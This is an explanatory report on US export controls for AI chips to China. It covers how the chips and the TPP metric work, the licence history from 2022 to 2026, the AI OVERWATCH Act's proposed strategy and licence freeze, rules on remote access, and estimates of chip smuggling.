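# National security strategy on adversary access to AI chips and China's own chip production

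## AI chips and export licences: the background

An AI chip is a processor designed to train or run artificial-intelligence models in data centres. The best-known ones come from Nvidia, an American company. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a US government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and two administrations have since changed the threshold several times. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in December 2025, would halt these licences until the government had given Congress a strategy on chip exports. The strategy would assess how the chips contribute to the military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities of China and other adversaries, and how many AI chips China can make itself. Officials who decide on licences face both questions whether or not the bill becomes law.

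### What an AI chip does, and its parts

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. Inference is the ongoing work of running the finished model to produce answers for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to running totals. An AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units that do this in parallel. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a frontier training run requires tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time while data travels between chips.

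Engineers use "chip" to mean either a single piece of processed silicon (a die) or the finished package. The package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory. A logic die's speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run, and how densely the factory can pack transistors. A more advanced "process node" packs them more densely. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than 850 square millimetres. Nvidia's Blackwell generation gets past that limit by joining two large dies in one package.

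The memory beside the logic die is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies with a very wide connection to the logic. Its bandwidth limits how fast the chip can generate an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new word. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can read its whole memory about 34 times a second (4,800 ÷ 141). If a model fills that memory, a single user can get at most about 34 words or word-fragments a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators can increase total output by serving many users on each pass, but that also takes more memory. Processing the user's prompt, the earlier step of inference, involves more arithmetic for each byte moved, so slow memory affects it less.

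Nvidia's comparison of its H200 and H100 chips gives some idea of how much memory and bandwidth affect performance. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the older H100, but nearly twice the memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth. Nvidia reported that the H200 ran Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast. These figures are preliminary, and Nvidia had the H200 work on 32 requests at a time and the H100 on eight. That favours the H200, though buyers want the extra memory so that they can handle more requests at once.

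Packaging places the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, because an ordinary circuit board cannot carry the thousands of short connections between them. Blackwell's interposer links two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Packaging is a separate manufacturing step, and a country that can make good logic dies still needs both HBM and packaging lines to produce AI chips.

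### Who makes the chips, the memory and the machines

American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the leading AI chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, including Nvidia's H100 and H200, which both use its 4N process. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the American firm Micron makes much of the rest. The machines in these factories come largely from US, Japanese and Dutch companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon.

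Anyone who wants leading AI chips in large numbers therefore has to go through companies in the United States or an allied country at nearly every step. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can still fall under US export controls because its production relies on American technology. US control over chip-making equipment is less secure, since much of it depends on allied governments. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf when senators proposed pressing allies to match US controls on chip-making machines, and applying US controls to allied firms if those governments refused.

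China has firms at each of these steps as well. Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips, SMIC makes logic dies and CXMT makes memory. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of SMIC's factories, which limits how densely it can pack transistors. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin. Much of the case for export controls depends on the view that a shortage of advanced chips is the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) quotes Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, expressing this view.

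### How the export rules measure a chip

Regulators need a number that tells them which chips are powerful enough to control. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP. Its official definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules and issues licences. The formula is:

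TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The formula includes the 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so the first two terms together usually match the speed on a datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length puts the two on the same scale. Where different number formats give different results, the highest result counts.

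For the H200, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A footnote on the datasheet, in the copy that circulates as AMAX's *HPC DATASHEET NVIDIA H200* (2024), marks that figure "with sparsity". It assumes that half the numbers in one of the inputs are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS counts only "dense" operations, without that shortcut, so the figure has to be halved:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

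1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200's TPP is therefore about 15,800, well below the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for chips it would consider licensing to China. The 16-bit figures give the same result (989.5 × 16). A reader who misses the footnote will get 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 is far above the ceiling.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. BIS leaves out dies with older, flat transistors. TechPowerUp's hardware database entry *NVIDIA GH100* lists the die in Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, at 814 square millimetres. This gives the H200 a performance density of about 19.4.

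A data-centre chip falls into the upper tier of the control list if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The H200 has more than three times the 4,800 TPP threshold and more than three times the 5.92 density threshold. The density test is meant to stop companies from selling several small chips in place of one big one. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 200 square millimetres is well under the 4,800 threshold, but its density is 10, so it is still in the upper tier. A lower tier covers weaker combinations. To escape both tiers, the designer would have to spread the same performance over more than 625 square millimetres of silicon, which is possible but wastes a lot of expensive wafer.

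Neither measure accounts for memory. The H100 and H200, for example, have the same TPP but perform quite differently in use. To address this, BIS controls HBM sold on its own if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and in January 2026 it set a ceiling on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP.

### What a licence is and who decides

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the government to require one. That authority also covers re-exports, where a chip already abroad moves to another country, and transfers between parties within one country. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

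That procedure covers single applications, but the rules behind it can come from elsewhere in the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes one of the bureau's own rules as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a licence review policy for each kind of item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials normally refuse. The exporter may still apply, and approval remains legally possible, but the burden lies entirely on the applicant. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The agency predicted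 about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

Under case-by-case review, officials keep full discretion to refuse a licence. The January 2026 rule applies this more lenient policy only to shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data centre in a third country, or if an exporter fails to supply the required certifications.

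### US decisions on chips for China, 2022 to 2026

The present controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting exports to China of advanced chips and items for supercomputers and chip-making. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule and made total processing performance (TPP) and performance density the tests for whether a chip is controlled. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall below the new thresholds, and sold it in China.

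In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025, then lifted it in July. In December 2025 it said it would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, and of AMD's comparable MI325X. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US Treasury could collect a 25 per cent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, defended the change by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to build its own.

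The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law with its rule of 15 January 2026. Little happened at first. The government granted H200 licences in May, and on 31 May BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies, including their operations abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing had its own doubts about letting the chips in. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, came only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000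 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2 per cent of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. In the previous quarter, H200 sales in China had come to less than 1 per cent.

In November BIS tightened the rules on remote access to computing power. Data centres anywhere in the world now come under a licence requirement if they provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The requirement took effect on 19 November, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets it out in detail. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

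Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, discussed the China business on a call with analysts. Nvidia is no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, and its sales forecast excludes them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report. So by mid-November 2026, Nvidia had stopped the licensed trade in H200s, less than a year after the government agreed to it.

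## What the strategy would have to contain

The AI OVERWATCH Act has gone through several versions since December 2025. The most detailed version before the final negotiations in Congress is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered it on 27 June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment calls the required document the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and lists six topics it must cover. It also stops all licences for advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern until Congress has received the strategy.

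### The freeze on licences

Every existing licence to send a covered chip to a country of concern would end on the day the act became law. The countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and the Secretary of State could add others that are under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies headquartered in these countries, so it would apply to a data centre in Malaysia if its owner's ultimate parent is in China. The licences that let ByteDance and Tencent buy H200s in 2026 would therefore lapse, even for chips meant for sites outside the mainland. Customers would keep the chips they already have, because the act only ends licences.

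The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then have to refuse each new application within one business day of receiving it. Officials could not make exceptions, though they can under a presumption of denial. This freeze would last until 14 days after the Secretary of Commerce submitted the strategy. After that, BIS would still have to send Congress certifications on each proposed licence and wait 30 days before issuing it. A licence could come no earlier than 44 days after the strategy's submission, and only if the exporter applied and BIS certified the sale on the day the freeze ended.

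### Covered and restricted chips

The act defines covered chips mainly by the two measures BIS already uses, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It adds tests for memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of links between chips. A chip above a higher set of thresholds is "restricted", and BIS would have to refuse every licence for it, with or without a strategy. A chip that meets any one test in a column falls into that column's category.

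| Measure | Covered | Restricted | Restricted, if first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 | 21,000 | 4,800 | 15,832 |
| TPP with performance density | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 1,600 with 21 | 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | 15,832 with 19.4 |
| Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,400 for memory, 1,100 for links, or 1,700 for both together | no test | no test | 4,800 for memory |

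The H200 is covered but not restricted, so BIS could license it again after the freeze. Its density is 19.4, just under the limit of 21. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer, exceed the 21,000 threshold.

The lower thresholds for newly marketed chips would matter more over time. If Nvidia launched a new chip today with the H200's specifications, it would be restricted. The lower thresholds look like a response to the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Chipmakers would still have some room to do the same. For example, a new chip with a TPP of 2,300 on a die of 814 square millimetres would have a density of 2.8 and fall below every threshold for a restricted chip. With fast memory it would be covered, and BIS could license it. Such a chip would be poor for training but useful for generating answers, where memory bandwidth matters most.

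The definition excludes central processing units and any chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. A powerful gaming card could therefore fall outside the act, regardless of how its buyer used it.

BIS could not change the thresholds until 24 months after the strategy was submitted. It would then have to consult the two committees that receive the strategy, at least 30 days before making a change, and the Commerce Department would have to send them an updated strategy. A majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, the interagency body that settles disputes over licences, would also have to agree. If the strategy reached Congress on 1 March 2027, the earliest change would come in March 2029. Until then, BIS could not loosen the thresholds or tighten them, for example by lowering the 21,000 line. It could apparently still bring more chips under the licence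 requirement by updating the Commerce Department's control list. The amendment covers any chip that falls under certain entries on that list, and it does not tie those entries to a particular date.

The amendment also loosens controls on some other exports. An American company that BIS designated as a "trusted United States person" could place covered chips in most other countries without a licence, provided it kept ownership and control of them. The company would also have to keep at least half of its total processing performance in the United States, meet security and customer-screening standards, and submit to yearly audits or attestations. Investors from countries of concern could own no more than 10 per cent of it.

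### The authors and the first five items

The Secretary of Commerce, whose department issues the licences, would write the strategy with the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. It would go to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. When BIS sends Congress a proposed licence, the amendment allows for an alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence. It makes no such allowance for the strategy, so Congress might never learn of a disagreement between the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department.

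The first item on the list is a whole-of-government framework to "win the artificial intelligence race". The amendment does not define winning, but its rules for individual licences contain two possible measures: the US lead in installed processing power, and the US share of the world market in AI models, cloud services and chips. These can conflict. When Nvidia sells chips to a Chinese company, its market share rises but the US lead in processing power shrinks. The strategy would have to specify one measure, or how much of one to give up for the other, before evidence could show whether a policy was working.

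The strategy would next have to explain how US security and the economy would be affected if China won. Nobody can observe this, so the strategy would have to rely on scenarios. The useful evidence would be about how long a lead in AI models lasts before rivals catch up, and what a country can do in that time that it could not do otherwise. For example, a lead of a few months might have large effects on cyber operations but almost none on weapons that take ten years to develop.

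The strategy must then assess the effect of foreign access to chips, chip-making machines and parts from the United States and its allies. For chips, this would require an estimate of the computing power that reaches China through each channel, including licensed purchases, smuggling and rental from data centres abroad. For machines and parts, it would require an estimate of how much of China's own output depends on them. It would be easy to count some chips twice. For example, if a Chinese factory prints logic dies on a Dutch machine, the resulting chips may appear both as the product of foreign equipment and as domestic production.

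The recommendations for policy changes depend on the other findings. To be useful, they would have to be based on a comparison of several policies, such as a full ban, a yearly cap, sales of older chips only, or supervised rental, using the same estimates for each. The comparison would also have to include each policy's cost to American firms, since losing revenue from China could lead them to spend less on research.

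The fifth item, which is the closest to an ordinary licence decision, covers how exports of covered chips would affect the military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities of each country of concern. Procurement records and technical papers could show which armed forces and agencies use American chips, and for what, but not how much further exports would add. If a Chinese military laboratory could do the same work on Huawei chips, or on a handful of chips it already has, another shipment adds little to its abilities. The strategy would have to include estimates of the difference a sale makes for Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba as well as China.

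### The production assessment

The final item is an assessment of how many covered chips China makes and how capable they are, for fiscal years 2026 and 2027. The US government's fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, so a strategy written this winter would contain a count for one year and mostly a forecast for the other. Analysts would need each factory's output of logic dies, the share of dies that work, the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the capacity of packaging lines, because the scarcest of these limits the total. They would also need each chip's specifications, since weaker chips fall outside the definition. Because covered chips differ in capability, the totals need a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

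The assessment must include a determination of whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make and use its own chips if its companies could buy American-designed ones. Much of the argument for selling, including David Sacks's defence of H200 sales, depends on the answer. Relevant evidence would include Chinese subsidies, factory construction and orders for domestic chips before and after each change in US policy. The wording makes a "yes" too easy, because any reduction counts, however small. A Chinese technology company might also buy fewer Huawei chips while the state kept funding new factories at the same rate. The determination would be of little help to an official weighing a licence unless it estimated the effects on chip purchases and on state support for production separately.

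The strategy must also compare China's output with that of the United States and its allies. Analysts can estimate shipments from the revenue that Nvidia and other listed companies publish, but the strategy must specify whether it counts chips by designer or by factory. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, the US figure is very large under the first method and much smaller under the second. Counting the United States and its allies together removes most of this problem. Output also differs from the computing power installed in a country, because chips cross borders after they leave the factory.

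The last part is a quantitative analysis of what countries of concern could do in AI if they relied only on their own chips, made with their own machines and parts. This condition is much stricter than "made in China", because it rules out the foreign lithography machines already in SMIC's factories and any stockpile of South Korean memory. Analysts would have to find the best domestic machine for each manufacturing step and estimate the yield of a factory that may not exist. They would then have to estimate the AI capability that the resulting computing power could support, which also depends on software and engineering skill. The drafters seem to have recognised the difficulty, since this is the only part they qualified with "to the extent feasible".

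### No deadline and no standard

The amendment sets no deadline for the Secretary of Commerce to submit the strategy. An administration that opposed exports could keep the freeze in place indefinitely by not submitting one. The administration would never have to defend a permanent ban on covered chips, because the law would describe the ban as temporary. The thresholds would also stay locked, since the 24-month lock period begins only when the strategy is submitted.

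An administration that favoured exports would have an incentive to submit the strategy quickly, because the freeze ends 14 days after submission, whatever Congress thinks of the document. A few pages under each of the six headings might be enough, since the amendment requires no minimum evidence or outside review, and neither committee has to approve the result. If the document left out one of the six items, a committee could argue that it had not received the required strategy and that the freeze still applied, but the amendment does not specify who would decide. The freeze would end even if the strategy concluded that H200 sales would help the Chinese military.

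That conclusion would still have some effect later, because BIS would have to certify for each licence that the sale would not harm national security, and members of Congress could compare the certification with the strategy. They could make the comparison publicly only if the strategy were public, and the amendment does not require an unclassified version.

The amendment sets no deadline for the strategy, although it gives BIS 90 days to issue the rules for trusted companies and the Pentagon 180 days to deliver a report. The omission is therefore unlikely to be the drafters' normal practice. Setting a deadline and requiring an unclassified version and a separate statement from the intelligence agencies would make delay or a thin submission less likely, but would not guarantee good analysis.

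### The Pentagon's annual report

Mast's amendment also requires the Secretary of Defense to report on how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, uses AI. The first report would be due within 180 days of enactment, and then one every year. Each must cover the PLA's modernisation, its force posture in the Western Pacific, and how it exploits access to advanced chips and AI from the United States and its allies. The Secretary would send the reports to the two Armed Services committees, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed.

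The freeze does not depend on the Pentagon's report, and the Commerce Department could submit its strategy first. That would waste findings that bear directly on what the chips do for China's military. Annual reports would also show change over time, which a single strategy cannot. However, the Pentagon's report is narrower than the strategy, since it covers only China's armed forces, leaves out the other countries of concern, and does not have to examine Chinese domestic surveillance.

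### The bill's path through Congress

Mast introduced the House bill, H.R. 6875, on 18 December 2025 with six other Republicans, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill. The original text called the document a "national security strategy". It locked the thresholds for 18 months, compared with 24 in later versions, and its list of countries included Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, according to Congress Docket's summary, *License requirement for exports of covered integrated circuits to countries of concern*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026) reports a committee statement that the bill would also write the security provisions of BIS's new H200 rule into law.

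Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced a Senate version on 30 April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), or S. 4456, had two other Republican sponsors and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. Its freeze and strategy clause match those in Mast's June amendment. It lacks the Pentagon report and a clause letting Congress block a particular licence by joint resolution.

The sponsors then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, Banks had the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had produced its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On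 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval. He agreed to attach the act along with the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chip-making equipment, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

House Republicans released the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the House could vote on it that week. The Senate would also have to pass it and the president would have to sign it, so the AI OVERWATCH Act was not yet law on that date.

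The bill's central provision, a ban on restricted chips, has no end date in Mast's June text, but press accounts suggest that the negotiators changed it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months and require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Faisal describes a ban of "at least 18 months" on chips of Blackwell's calibre and a 30-day window in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips.

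Neither account mentions a strategy, a freeze on all covered chips or the end of existing licences, but the strategy clause may still survive. "At least 18 months" could refer to the old lock on the thresholds, which in the December 2025 bill ran for 18 months from the strategy's submission. If so, the clause or something like it remains, and the ban would last longer if the strategy came late. McGuire's "next 18 months" fits better with a period that starts when the act becomes law, and such a ban would not need a strategy. Whether the clause survives matters most for the H200, because without the wider freeze BIS could go on licensing it under whatever congressional review remains.

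### The case for requiring a strategy, and against

Supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act regard AI chips as closer to weapons than to ordinary goods. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls them the foundation on which countries will build advanced militaries. Mast has called them "the cutting edge of warfare". Congress already reviews major arms sales, and supporters think it should have a similar say over chips.

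That argument supports oversight but does not by itself show that a strategy must come first. A better reason is what happened in 2025, when the administration reversed its H20 ban within months and then agreed to allow sales of the H200. The two sides of the debate made opposite predictions about how China would respond. A written strategy would commit the government to one prediction, with figures that others could later check. The order also matters because the government can stop future shipments but cannot practically recall chips from a Chinese data centre.

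The main objection concerns presidential authority. The legal-affairs site Lawfare reports that Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, criticised the bill. It describes the dispute as partly about whether Congress or the president controls export policy. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* points out that Congress could stop H200 sales that the executive branch had explicitly allowed.

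The objection is fairly weak legally. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president's authority over chip exports rests largely on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress can amend. The word "veto" also overstates what Congress would gain. The June amendment relies on a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

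The practical objection is stronger. A president negotiating with Beijing can offer or withhold licences, and a freeze in law removes that option for as long as it lasts. But the June text lets the administration decide when to submit the strategy, so it could restore the option within weeks. The permanent ban on restricted chips would constrain a president far more, because the Commerce Department could not lift it by issuing a document.

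Others object to the restrictions themselves. China's government called the plan to put the three chip measures into the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied in 2025 with White House support to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. A freeze would cost Nvidia little for now, since it has already stopped selling H200s to China and expects no revenue there. But a freeze with no end date would make it hard for the company to return to the market, because Chinese customers could not plan data centres around chips that might never arrive.

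## What counts as access to a chip

A freeze on licences would stop legal shipments of American AI chips to Chinese companies, but a company can still rent time on chips in another country and use them over the internet. Since the strategy would have to assess foreign access to chips, its findings depend heavily on whether renting counts as access.

A workable definition of access to a chip is the ability to run one's own programs on it for a known length of time, whoever owns it and wherever it is. Under this definition, a person in Shanghai who uses an American chatbot has access to a model but not to the chips it runs on, because the American company decides what those chips run. Time matters because a customer may rent a chip for only a month. Ten thousand chips running for a month do about as much arithmetic as 830 running for a year, but only the larger group could finish a big training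 run within that month. The strategy would therefore need figures for both the largest number of chips a company can use at once and the total computing it can do in a year.

### What a licence rule covers

Chinese organisations get access to American chips in four main ways. Some buy them under licence, as ByteDance and Tencent did in 2026. Some buy diverted chips, which sellers have sent to China without the required licence. Some buy chips through subsidiaries abroad and run them in data centres there. Others rent time on chips that a foreign cloud company owns.

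The US government keeps more control over rented chips than over diverted ones. A renter loses access if Washington makes the cloud company end the contract, while the buyer of a diverted chip keeps it, though without Nvidia's support. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Tan (2026) argues that rented chips are good enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site.

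Export law applies when a chip moves or changes hands. In the text Congress has published, the AI OVERWATCH Act's licence clause depends only on where the recipient or its ultimate parent is based, not on who the recipient's customers are. BIS now goes further than this clause.

| Form of access | AI OVERWATCH licence clause | BIS rules, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase by a company in China | Licence required | Licence required |
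| Diversion to China | Illegal, but officials must detect it | Illegal, but officials must detect it |
| Purchase by a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Licence required | Licence required |
| Rental from a non-Chinese owner abroad | No licence required | Licence required for shipments to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |
| Rental from a data centre in the United States | No licence required | No licence required |

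### A Chinese company renting in Malaysia

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has an arrangement in Malaysia that gives it access to Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the US government does not let Chinese companies buy. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes the arrangement as a test of the rules. The provider is Aolani, a cloud company that had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH clause does not require a licence for Aolani's chips as long as the company's ultimate parent is outside the countries of concern, even though ByteDance has access to them in practice.

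BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access closes much of this gap, but only if the exporter knows about the Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A $2.5 billion arrangement is far above that.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. An owner who starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive also needs a licence. Data centres that supplied this much computing power before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil,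 whoever the customers are, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. This exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance because TikTok depends on such a system. ByteDance reportedly wants the Malaysian chips for research and development, which the exception would not cover. But the same chips can do both kinds of work, and an official would need to see what programs they run to know which kind they are doing.

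### A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore

If a Chinese company owns the Singapore firm that buys the chips, both the bill and the current BIS rules require a licence. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. Many companies thought it had lapsed in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's analysis, explains that BIS rejected this view in its reminder of 31 May 2026 and treated the 2023 requirement as having been in force throughout.

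Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a claim that Chinese subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips during that year. This figure is much less reliable than the smuggling estimates below, which have a published method. The legal dispute over whether the requirement had lapsed also affects whether the strategy would classify these purchases as lawful or as violations, but the companies have the same access to the chips either way.

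Ownership can also be hard to establish. A Singapore company might have a Chinese founder and mostly Chinese customers but no Chinese parent. BIS tried to simplify a related problem in 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least 50 per cent owned by them. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, according to former National Security Council official David Feith's June 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*.

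### A civilian cloud company with a military customer

Suppose BIS licenses H200s for a civilian cloud company in China, and the company later rents them to a military laboratory. The chips don't move, so nobody has to apply for another licence. BIS anticipated this in its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), which requires the buyer, among other conditions, to screen its customers rigorously and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

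This condition makes the rental a breach, but the Chinese company has to do the screening. It may not recognise a military customer that rents through an ordinary-looking firm, and its own government may want it to accept the customer. US officials would have trouble checking from outside. The strategy should therefore estimate how much of a licensed buyer's computing power other organisations could obtain.

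### How many chips have reached China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways, by estimating how many chips left legal supply chains and how many changed hands on China's grey market.

The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists found between 10 and 80 per cent of the traffic, most likely about a quarter. This detection rate affects the result more than any other assumption. If 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents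 reached China, the total is 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and fewer than 190,000 at 80 per cent.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the reported computing power. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged people at Super Micro, a large American server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. The accused included a co-founder who sat on its board. Feith told the Senate that it would be the largest export-control case in US history. But the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, so Epoch AI counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

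The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but the shortfall doesn't prove that they did. The best-established cases are much smaller. For example, a plea deal in the prosecution of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China.

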